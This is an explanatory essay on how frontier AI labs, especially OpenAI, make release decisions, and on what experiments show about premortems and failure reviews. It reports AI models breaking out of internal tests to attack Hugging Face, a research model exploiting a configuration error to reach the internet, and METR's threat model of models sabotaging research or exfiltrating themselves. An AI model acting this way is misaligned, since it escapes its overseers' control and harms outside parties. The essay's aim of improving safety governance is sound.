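# Premortems and reviews of past failures in frontier AI release decisions

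## How a frontier lab decides to release a model, and where past or imagined failures enter

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such systems can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before letting anyone use a new model, a lab makes a release decision, in which it judges what could go wrong and whether it has done enough about it. Labs often do this in stages. They may give a model to their own staff first, then to selected customers, then to the public, with a separate decision at each stage.

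People in spaceflight, medicine and aviation face a similar problem and have tried two remedies. In a premortem, they imagine before going ahead that the plan has failed, and explain why. In a review, they study failures that really happened. Either might help an AI lab, or might only lengthen its list of worries without changing what it releases or when. Much depends on when in the decision people raise a concern, and on who has the power to act on it.

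A safety framework is a lab's rules for assessing severe risks and deciding which safeguards a model needs. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. Nine of the twelve set conditions under which they would halt a deployment, and all twelve described some form of accountability. OpenAI is a good worked example because it has published who advises, who decides and who can overrule.

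### The steps at OpenAI

The main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025). It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas where a model's abilities might lead to harm on that scale: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, staff describe how the harm could come about (a threat model) and set two levels of capability, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while a Critical model opens a new kind of route with "no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without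 human help.

OpenAI first runs every model covered by the framework through a set of automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a capability level. The testers try to draw out everything the model can do, so they use a version that almost never refuses. They record the results, with any notes on interpreting them, in a Capabilities Report.

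The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached a level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies, or evaluation by outsiders. If the model has reached the High level, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways the harm could happen in this deployment, match each to a safeguard, give evidence that the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes.

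OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The final decision belongs to what OpenAI calls Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who can accept the remaining risk and approve the release. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review Leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

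OpenAI can still release a model that reaches a level, but it must have stronger safeguards in place. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that two models it released in November 2026 both met the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry.

The outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the pace. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the filters around the model switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, though variants with the full production safeguards had refused them all along. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report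 on November 13, and the public launch followed on November 17. Evidence can still change a model this late, but anyone who wants to raise an unfamiliar worry has only days or weeks to do it.

### Where judgment decides

From the outside this can look like a machine for turning test scores into decisions. At three points at least, it isn't.

A lab has to choose which risks to test for. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Each of these criteria is open to argument. A danger that nobody can yet test for is not "measurable", though OpenAI may put it on a secondary list for research. A risk is "net new" if the harm could not happen in the same way without frontier AI, so the risks OpenAI tracks most closely are the least likely to appear in any record of past failures. OpenAI partly acknowledges this in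 a footnote, where it calls past deployments an important source on existing risks but adds that new risks may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred. People have to identify those harms largely by imagining them. The first version of OpenAI's framework included a workstream for this, meant to find "unknown unknowns". It also provided for safety drills, which the company gave lower priority in 2025 in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards.

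Test results can also be ambiguous. OpenAI writes that it bases its findings on capability levels on "holistic judgment" as well as test results, and it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. In August 2026, after early tests of a coming model, Astra, gave strong but inconclusive results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It also said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. After more testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model did meet the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. The cautious reading was correct in this case, but one case is little evidence of how often it will be.

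The last decision is whether to delay the release, and for how long. No test score settles that. The Safety Advisory Group's own rules say it tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with severe risk. This is sensible, but it also tilts the group toward small corrections. A lab can also delay only part of a release by rolling the model out in phases. OpenAI did this with Astra from September 3, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). Later that month, the company pulled the release of GPT-6.1, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026).

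A past failure clearly influenced one of these decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a hold on its largest planned training run. The two main reasons were the uncertain findings on Astra and an incident the month before in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. That failure was weeks old and known across the industry, so nobody needed a special procedure to remember it. It is harder to account for a small failure that happened two years ago in another team and that nobody making the decision has heard of.

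### Letting staff use a model is also a release

So far "release" has mostly meant the public launch. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives reasons for a wider meaning. METR argued that labs' safety policies concentrated on testing just before a model reached the public. Carmakers and toy makers also test this way, which suits products that mainly endanger the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm outsiders before its public launch. Thieves may steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Employees may misuse the model. Or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's control. Testing just before the public launch comes too late to prevent these harms.

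METR wanted labs to keep those tests but also to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at a minimum before widespread internal use. The risk behind this request is harder to call speculative now than it was then, because OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models broke out of internal tests and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's 2025 framework already addressed part of the argument. It covered significant agents (models that act on their own over many steps) even when only staff used them, and it required some safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model at the High level in cybersecurity. By November 2026 the company had gone further. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes three stages (research, employee use and external release), with a safety review before a model moves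 from one to the next. Before a public release, OpenAI also examines the alerts the model triggered during internal use. The decision to deploy a model internally therefore carries its own risks, and internal use also provides much of the evidence about failure.

### Imagined failures and recorded ones

A premortem is an exercise in which a team assumes its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. At an AI lab, the organiser might ask the team to imagine that it is three months after launch and they have had to withdraw the model, then to write down what happened. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as though it had already happened. Threat modelling also involves imagination, but a threat modeller can conclude that the danger is remote, while participants in a premortem have to assume the failure happened and explain it.

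The other techniques start from real events. A postmortem is a written account of a failure that covers what happened, why, and what will change. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. One episode at OpenAI in September 2026 looks like a near miss. EconoTimes reports that a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, that monitors detected it, and that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. An incident database is a searchable collection of reports of failures and harms.

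A failure review is any procedure that requires decision makers to look at earlier failures before they decide. A postmortem would count if the Safety Advisory Group had to read it before recommending a launch, but not if it were simply filed away. OpenAI has moved somewhat in this direction on paper. For example, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* includes investigations of incidents among its guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

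One reason premortems and reviews of past failures might help is that people who have spent months on a launch tend to overestimate its chances of success. Having to write a believable story of how it failed, or read a true account of a similar launch that failed, may lower their estimate.

Another is that people keep doubts to themselves. An engineer who speaks up the week before a launch may have to contradict friends and annoy a superior over a worry that may well be wrong. In a premortem, everyone is assigned to find fault, so the same remark is easier to make. A reporting channel is another way to address the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). A channel helps people who already know they have a concern, while a premortem may also bring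 out concerns they had not yet put into words.

Teams also don't always share what they know about past failures. The security team may remember an incident that the people preparing a biology assessment have never heard of. Failure reviews and incident databases help more here than a premortem, which can only draw on what the participants already know or can imagine. How much this matters depends on how a lab organises its safety work. According to a Financial Times story covered in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 and divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, and says that the leaders for each subject all report to its head of safety. TNW worried that no single team now had the whole picture, but also said that risk analysts who sit next to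 the engineers may get more done than a central office that files warnings without acting on them. With the work divided by subject, the biology reviewers learn about a cyber incident only if someone tells them.

Hindsight bias makes recorded failures seem more predictable than they were. A reader of a postmortem can easily think "we would have caught that" and feel safer than before.

### Four effects, and how they come apart

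Someone who claims that premortems or failure reviews "work" may mean that these techniques change the risks people list, how confident people are, what people decide, or what then happens in the world.

In an invented case, ten people at a lab are about to release a coding agent. They have listed six risks, and on average they give the launch a 90% chance of getting through its first month without a serious incident. A premortem adds nine more risks, including that the agent, told to free up disk space, might delete a customer's backups. Their average estimate drops to 70%. Everyone agrees that the session went well, and the organiser sends the notes to the executive in charge. But nobody has the job of turning new risks into tests, no rule requires a delay when confidence falls, and the executive assumes that an existing permission prompt covers the problem. The agent is released on schedule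 with its safeguards unchanged, and in the second week it deletes a customer's backups.

This premortem succeeded on the first two effects, because the team named the failure that later occurred and became less confident. It changed neither the decision nor the outcome. If the lab had required a test for every new item that two or more people wrote down, the decision might have changed, though with a poor test the outcome might still have been the same.

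The second effect, lower confidence, is an improvement only if it makes the team better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities more closely match how often the events occur. If 90% of launches like this one go smoothly, the team's first estimate was accurate and the premortem made it worse, regardless of what happened to the backups. The fourth effect is the hardest to observe, because when a lab delays a model, fixes something and then has a quiet launch, nobody can see how the launch would have gone without the delay.

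## Experiments on premortems: reasons and confidence

Researchers have mostly studied the first two effects, on the risks people list and on their confidence, because they can measure both in about an hour without waiting for a real project to succeed or fail. Even so, there is little research. In an MBA project, *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, Dickinson (2018) got 278,000 results from a web search about premortems but could describe only a handful of studies. The best-known number in the field is a misquotation.

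### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a two-page *Harvard Business Review* article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). It has five steps:

1. The team gets a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For the next few minutes, everyone silently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
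4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. They keep going until they have recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Most of the premortem procedure helps people raise criticisms they would otherwise withhold out of politeness. Participants write alone, so they can't adjust their answers to match the boss's. Once the project manager, who probably has the most invested in the plan, has named a flaw in it, a junior engineer can more easily name another.

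The last step is weaker because Klein leaves the list with the project manager, who doesn't have to respond to any particular item on it. The team in the invented case, whose coding agent deleted a customer's backups, could have followed Klein's article exactly.

Klein supports the method mainly with stories. In one, a team was building algorithms for military planners running an air campaign. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting said during the premortem that one algorithm wouldn't fit easily on some of the laptops in the field, so users who needed quick answers would wait hours. The algorithm's developers already had a fast shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another story, a senior executive blamed the imagined failure on a lack of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, though nobody had mentioned time limits in the 90-minute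 kickoff meeting.

Klein invented the method and chose these stories, so they are weak evidence that it usually works. But they do illustrate how it could work. In both, someone in the room already knew about the problem, and in the first, someone also had the solution.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

The only experimental support Klein cites is research that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. Klein writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

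Collins explains in *The premortem* that Mitchell and colleagues compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. The first group came up with about 30% more reasons for the event. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

Klein's word "correctly" therefore adds a lot to the study's finding. To justify it, the researchers would have had to wait for real outcomes, establish what caused them, and check how many people had named the cause. Suppose one team lists ten reasons why a launch might go wrong, and a similar team, imagining that it did go wrong, lists thirteen. The extra three might include the one that matters, or they might add nothing useful.

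Other writers have passed the error on. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for people who build machine-learning systems, repeats it almost word for word. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of how clinics can help patients stop smoking, credits prospective hindsight with a 30% gain in the accuracy of "identifying future outcomes", which turns a claim about explaining events into one about predicting them. A safety team that wants to justify holding a premortem can cite Mitchell and colleagues only for the finding that prospective hindsight produces a longer list of reasons.

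A premortem differs from the ordinary question "what could go wrong?" in two ways that might explain the longer list. People imagine themselves at a later date, and they are told the outcome is certain. An organiser could make either change alone. Asking "Three months from now this launch may or may not have failed; what would explain a failure?" changes only the date, while asking "This launch is going to fail; why?" removes only the doubt.

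Collins's summary of the 1989 result emphasises certainty. If that is right, an organiser doesn't need to ask people to imagine being in the future, but does have to present the failure as certain. "Imagine that things may have gone badly" would spoil the exercise, because people could answer that things probably went fine.

### How far confidence falls

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, tested whether a premortem makes people less sure of a plan. They gave 178 university students a plan for responding to H1N1, the virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic. Dickinson lists five conditions: doing a premortem, writing pros and cons, writing only cons, critiquing the plan, and a control group that did none of these. Confidence fell most in the premortem group. According to Collins, the drop was about twice as large as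 among students who wrote pros and cons or only cons.

The cons-only group is the most useful comparison. Those students also concentrated on the plan's weaknesses, but nobody told them that it had failed. Announcing the failure therefore seems to do more than make people think about problems. Veinott and colleagues attribute the effect to both the certainty of the failure and the focus on reasons for it.

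In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott separated those two ingredients differently. They asked 53 students to consider a scenario in which the university's IT department reports a possible breach and gives everyone five days to change their email password or lose access to the network. One group imagined that this plan had failed completely and explained why. Another imagined that it had succeeded completely, which the researchers call a "promortem". A control group did an unrelated filler task. All the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after their task.

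Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than the others, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect. They were also the only group to differ from the control group. Students in the promortem group had also imagined a later date when the outcome was certain, so doing that isn't enough to lower confidence, and people apparently have to explain a failure.

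The two experiments have consistent results, but they are weak evidence for what a lab would want to know. The first divided 178 students among five conditions, or about 36 in each, and the second divided 53 among three, or about 18 in each. In groups of 18, a difference usually has to be large to reach statistical significance, so the published figure is likely to be too high. The experiments are also not very independent of each other. Veinott worked on both, and Klein helped run the first.

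The bigger weakness is that the students had little at stake, since they hadn't written the plans and wouldn't be held responsible for them. Klein argues that a premortem tempers the "damn-the-torpedoes attitude" of people who are overinvested in a project, but neither experiment included such people. Engineers who have spent a year on a model might have more excess confidence to lose than a student reading about a password reset, but they might also defend the model harder. Neither plan had a real outcome to compare with the ratings, so the experiments can't show whether the students who lost confidence became better calibrated.

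The evidence from exams, where students have more at stake, is less encouraging. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure around the time of a real exam. They found that the content of the thoughts mattered in combination with how easily they came to mind. By that logic, a team that struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail could conclude that failure is unlikely, so asking for a long list could backfire.

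Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, later tried and failed to reproduce one result from that work, that students become less overconfident if they list reasons they might do poorly. They advised caution about the original conclusions. Students in this kind of study only consider that they might do badly, so it doesn't test Klein's procedure. But the failed replication is a reason to doubt that listing ways to fail reliably lowers confidence.

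### The rebound

After listing problems, the students in the flu experiment wrote solutions, and their confidence went up again. Collins notes that it rose most in the premortem group.

One innocent explanation is that the premortem group's confidence had fallen furthest and so had the most room to recover. Some of the recovery may also have been justified, because good fixes improve a plan. But the students had only written their fixes down, and hadn't carried any out or checked that they would work.

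This matters for a team that lists mitigations just before a launch. In the invented case, the premortem lowered the team's average estimate of a smooth first month from 90% to 70%. Suppose the team then spends another twenty minutes on solutions. Next to "deletes a customer's backups", someone writes "add a confirmation prompt", and everyone agrees that this sounds sensible. After this discussion the average has risen to 85%, although the software hasn't changed. If the organiser asks for a final estimate at the end of the meeting, which is the natural time to ask, the executive hears only the 85% figure.

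Early in a project, people may go on to build the prompt and test whether it works. A week before launch, they may only have time to write the idea down. So the later a team holds its premortem, the more of the recovered confidence will come from fixes that have been written down but not built.

An organiser can easily guard against this by asking for estimates before anyone proposes a solution and again afterwards, then giving the decision maker both sets. Treating a mitigation as an open item until someone has tested it would also help. OpenAI's Safeguards Report already requires evidence that each safeguard works. Klein's procedure has no equivalent requirement, so a lab that adopts it would have to add one. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example because the testers could see OpenAI's fix working.

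*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams, 68 people in all, who held premortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. On average, each team came up with 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 mitigations. Many of the reasons concerned the complexity of the game, such as having too many levels. The obvious remedy was to scale back the design, and the researchers were surprised that few teams did so.

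All ten teams held premortems, so there is no way to tell how many of these problems they would have noticed anyway. The teams were willing to write down nearly any mitigation, but most balked at giving up part of what they wanted to build. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be delaying a model or releasing it with fewer abilities. An organiser could ask for at least one mitigation of that kind, though no experiment has shown that asking would be enough.

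### Whether the extra risks are any good

Mitchell and colleagues only counted reasons. The most serious attempt to find out whether premortems produce better reasons is *How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016), in which a "black swan" is a hard-to-predict risk with potentially catastrophic results.

Gallop and colleagues recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Dickinson adds that the participants came from government and the defence industry, and that 51 used the premortem and 50 used brainstorming.

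Every team then assessed the same plan, in which engineers would add a proximity fuse to a torpedo with a contact fuse. A contact fuse sets off the warhead when the torpedo hits its target, and a proximity fuse sets it off when the torpedo comes close enough. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

Gallop and colleagues watched the sessions and counted how often people offered a new risk, built on someone else's idea, brought in a different perspective or criticised an idea. They also surveyed the participants afterwards. A panel of senior faculty members, who didn't know which technique each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each proposed change for creativity and usefulness. An item counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both of its criteria.

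The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks, so the panel could check whether any team had named them. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what Klein's word "correctly" implies.

Collins reports that the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks, proposed better changes to the plan, and were more successful at naming the risks that the original planners had missed. Gallop and colleagues think this is partly because premortems overcome "deliberate ignorance", in which people avoid knowing about a problem. The premortem may not have done better on every measure, though. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), describes it as superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that there were others where it wasn't.

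This is much better evidence than students' ratings of a flu plan. The participants were professionals, the task resembled their work, and the judges didn't know who had used which technique. But people in a team influence each other, so the sample should be counted in teams, and with four to six people in each, there were only about nine to twelve teams per technique. The study also used only one scenario. Some participants may have known of similar weapons failures, in which case the premortem helped them remember a risk rather than imagine one. That would still be useful, but less so for harms that have never occurred.

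Requiring risks to be creative is awkward too, because dull risks can be serious. A panel that rewards creativity might well have marked down anyone who warned of a configuration error like the one behind OpenAI's near miss in September 2026. Gallop and colleagues were looking for black swans, so their scoring suited their purpose. A lab that copies it should count plausible but dull risks separately.

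Brainstorming is also a fairly weak baseline. The torpedo experiment didn't test whether premortems improve on anything like OpenAI's existing threat modelling and expert testing. Its result supports replacing an open-ended "any concerns?" meeting with a premortem, but we don't yet know whether a premortem would add much to a careful threat model.

Two other studies that Dickinson describes also favor premortems. In a 2009 experiment, Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa asked 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms to identify ways fraud might occur. The auditors who used a premortem did better than those who brainstormed on both the number and the quality of the risks they identified. Getting a similar result with a different profession and problem makes the torpedo result look less like a fluke. In 2014, Faily, Parkin and Lyle used premortems to assess cybersecurity risks and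 found that people without a technical background could readily contribute. A lab could take that as a reason to invite support or policy staff, who may know things that engineers don't about how customers use a model.

### Who takes part, and when

Organisers often have trouble getting everyone into one room before a launch, so it would help to know whether people can do a premortem alone. In a second experiment, Keysor and colleagues had 43 students do premortems on the same password plan, some individually and some in groups. The researchers expected groups to lose more confidence, but they found no significant difference in confidence or in how well the students thought they understood the plan. Earlier research had found that groups brainstorm fewer unique ideas than the same number of people working alone, and the researchers took their result as a sign that working in a group did no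 damage.

A sample of 43 people is too small to support that reading. If they were split evenly, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the whole effect of the premortem in the first experiment. Groups could be noticeably better or worse, and the experiment could miss it. For now, Klein's mixture of private writing and shared reading seems a reasonable compromise. If staff can't meet, these results are no reason to skip the writing.

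Timing is harder to fix, because Klein designed the premortem for the beginning of a project and a release decision comes near the end. The experiments, too, mostly had people assess plans that they could still change on paper. Dickinson proposed repeating the premortem halfway through a project, as a "midmortem", based on a 1988 study by Connie Gersick. Gersick followed eight task forces and found that they settled into a way of working at their first meeting, became open to change around the midpoint, and were hard to influence after that. The 14 executive MBA students who gave feedback on the midmortem liked the idea, but their feedback doesn't show whether it works. If AI projects follow the same pattern as Gersick's task forces, launch week is one of the worst times for a lab to hold its only premortem. Holding it before internal deployment would be better, and before the main training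 run better still.

More recent work varies the method. Gandhi (2021) ran larger online studies, one with 937 people, in which participants could also act on the reasons they had listed. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), which concerns forecasting by language models, includes a premortem prompt. The model has to imagine that the consensus forecast turned out badly wrong because it was too high, and explain what people missed. Then it has to do the same for a forecast that was too low.

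Klein's version covers only failure, so it pushes confidence in one direction. A lab could use the two-way format, with half the team explaining why they had to withdraw the model three months after launch and the other half explaining why they had delayed it for three months over a danger that turned out not to exist.

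## Experiments on premortems: accuracy, action and side effects

Lower confidence helps only if it makes a team's probabilities more accurate, and the experiments on confidence had no real outcomes to check those probabilities against. Simple arithmetic can still show what a premortem would have to do to improve a team's forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

If a team is well calibrated, then about 20% of the launches to which it gives a 20% risk of a serious incident will have one. Forecasters usually score their probabilities with the Brier score. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and subtract o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the result, then average over all the forecasts:

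Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which uses the Brier score to test AI forecasters, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their real belief. An engineer who thinks the risk is 20% would worsen their expected score by saying 5% to please an executive, or 50% to be cautious.

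Suppose a lab makes ten releases, and two of them go badly. Four teams forecast the risk of a bad release:

| Stated risk | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for all ten | (2 × 0.95² + 8 × 0.05²) ÷ 10 | 0.1825 |
| 20% for all ten | (2 × 0.80² + 8 × 0.20²) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
| 50% for all ten | (10 × 0.50²) ÷ 10 | 0.25 |
| 60% for the two bad ones, 5% for the rest | (2 × 0.40² + 8 × 0.05²) ÷ 10 | 0.034 |

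The team that puts the risk at 5% is complacent. If a premortem led it to estimate 20% for every launch, its score would improve slightly. If the team overreacted and said 50%, its score would be worse than before. A team gains much more by telling risky launches from safe ones, as the last team did when it worried about the right two.

*Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes the classic way to separate these two skills, which is to split the Brier score into a calibration score and a refinement score. Calibration measures how far each stated probability is from the actual rate of bad outcomes among the launches that received it. Refinement measures how mixed the outcomes are within each of those groups. The team that says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 20% of its launches went badly. Its score of 0.16 comes entirely from refinement, because it put two disasters in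 the same group as eight quiet launches. The last team's score of 0.034 comes entirely from calibration, mostly because the launches it rated at 60% all went badly. Its forecasts are much more useful than the constant 20%, even though they are less well calibrated.

Calibration still matters when somebody has to act on the probability. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* warns that overconfident forecasters can score well if they separate the cases well, but anyone who has to weigh risks against losses needs accurate probabilities. If delaying a release causes a loss of 1 unit, a bad release causes a loss of 10, and a delay always prevents the harm, then delay is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 10%. The complacent team releases everything and loses 20 units. The teams at 20% and 50% delay everything and lose 10. The team that can tell the cases apart delays two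 releases and loses 2.

In this example, even an indiscriminate loss of confidence helps, because it makes the complacent team worried enough to delay. But if a bad release causes a loss of only 4 units, delay is worthwhile only when the risk of a bad release is above 25%. The team that puts the risk at 20% correctly releases everything and loses 8 units, while the team that puts it at 50% delays everything and loses 10. Whether lower confidence helps depends on where the team started, how far it moved and how large the losses from mistakes are.

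### Everyone assessed the same plan

None of the main premortem experiments could have detected the large gain, because each tested only one plan. Veinott and colleagues gave everyone the same flu plan, Keysor and colleagues gave everyone the same password plan, and Gallop and colleagues gave every team the same torpedo plan. An experiment with one plan can show whether confidence rises or falls, but not whether it falls further for bad plans than for good ones.

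A better experiment would use a set of real plans, some of which had failed, and check whether a premortem lowered people's confidence mainly in the failed ones. Keysor and colleagues list forecasts among the outcomes for future studies. A lab could try a rough version using other companies' old product launches, as long as participants didn't know how the launches had turned out.

A lab's own launches would take too long to show whether a team's risk estimates are accurate. If the true risk of a bad release is 20%, there is still about one chance in nine that ten releases in a row go smoothly, and a team that underestimated the risk would then seem to have been right. Nobody would want to test forecasts of the catastrophic harms that OpenAI's framework covers by waiting for them to happen. A lab could instead score its teams on smaller events that resolve quickly, such as whether outside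 testers will get past a particular filter, but skill at forecasting those may not carry over to catastrophes.

A study of AI models comes closer to the right test. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave 100 yes-or-no questions about late 2024 to four models of that period, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions covered topics such as elections, the weather and whether four of SpaceX's Starship launches would reach space that year. The researchers tried 38 versions of the prompt, including a premortem.

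The premortem prompt improved the average Brier score by 0.008 compared with a plain request for a probability, a difference far from statistically significant. The models had plenty of room to improve, since their scores of about 0.21 to 0.23 weren't much better than answering 50% every time. Only two prompts had a clear effect, and both made the forecasts worse. One told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, a formal method for updating probabilities on new evidence. The premortem prompt also didn't make the models more hesitant. With it, their forecasts averaged 15.4 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt.

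These models are now very old, and the result is weak evidence about how premortems work for people. A premortem is partly a way to get past politeness and fear of the boss, and those pressures are absent when a model answers a question alone. The experiment is evidence against the idea that imagining failure reliably improves reasoning by itself.

### Whether people do anything about it

The largest studies of premortems in people also looked at action. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three preregistered studies, meaning that they committed to their methods in advance, and one pilot. The total was 2,345 people:

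| Task | People | Paid for results |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting NBA basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Predicting fantasy football results | 708 | Yes |
| Reaching a personal health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

Participants made a prediction or set a goal. Some then did a premortem. Depending on the study, others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Those who did an exercise listed at least two reasons for the result they had imagined. Everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing some research or changing their prediction, and rated their confidence. (In the pilot, the rating came before the chance to act.)

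The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also changed what people blamed. Those who imagined failing were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than their own skill or effort. The researchers found no difference in how much people did to improve their results.

Blaming luck may be accurate in sport, but Gandhi and colleagues call it a self-serving bias because people who imagined success relied less on luck to explain it. A release team could show the same bias. "A hostile government attacked us" and "customers ignored the instructions" are both reasonable items for a premortem list, but neither requires anyone in the room to change anything. "We skipped the permissions check because we were late" is more awkward to write and much easier to fix. An organiser could ask each person for at least one cause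 that the team itself controls. This would give the team a list it could act on, though it might not lead to more action, because Gandhi and colleagues haven't shown that blaming outside causes is what stopped people from acting.

The lack of a difference in action among more than two thousand participants is harder to dismiss than a null result from 43 students. But the online participants could not affect a basketball game, and an hour of extra research may not have been worth the prize. The health study is more troubling, because people have some control over their own health goals. Gandhi and colleagues published the work again in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* in 2022.

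### The cadets who made fewer errors

*Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment with a more encouraging result. Working in small teams, 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University took on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team checked its plan with a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and used its normal method for the rest.

When the teams used the premortem, they made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors (fouls on the course). They took no longer to finish the course overall. The researchers later gave the number of cadets as 52.

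Unlike nearly all the other experiments, this one provides direct evidence on the fourth effect, what then happens in the world. The comparison is also stronger than the sample size suggests, because each team served as its own control, so a naturally careful team couldn't bias the result. The cadets may also have kept imagining failure in the challenges where they were supposed to use their normal method, which would have hidden part of the benefit. But if the teams had four to six members, there were only eight to twelve teams. Fouls on a training course are also minor mistakes that the team discovers almost at once.

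Dickinson also describes a 2017 study by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford of 187 undergraduates in six classes. Teams that held premortems reportedly became better at taking other people's perspectives, stayed better all semester, and took action to improve their results. With only six classes, though, a good teacher might have had much the same effect.

The cadet experiment was small, so chance may explain why the cadets did better when the online participants didn't even try harder. The two groups also had different things to gain from acting. The cadets were about to carry out their own plan and could agree to change it. If someone said "we failed because the last person had no way across", the team could fix that before it set off. The online participants mostly worried about events they couldn't influence.

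The researchers also measured different things. Gandhi and colleagues recorded whether people took an extra step, such as doing research, while the researchers who studied cadets counted mistakes. A cadet may avoid a mistake by remembering during the exercise what the team said might go wrong, without taking any extra step beforehand.

The game developers that Roose and colleagues studied seem to fit this explanation. Like the cadets, they were in charge of their own plans, but few would cut back an overcomplicated game. Apparently the change has to be easy to make, as well as within people's power. That is discouraging for a lab in launch week, when some of the most useful changes are hard to make and the people who see the problem often can't order them. It is another reason to hold the premortem before internal deployment, when an engineer may still be able to restrict a model's permissions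 without delaying a launch.

### Long lists and vivid stories

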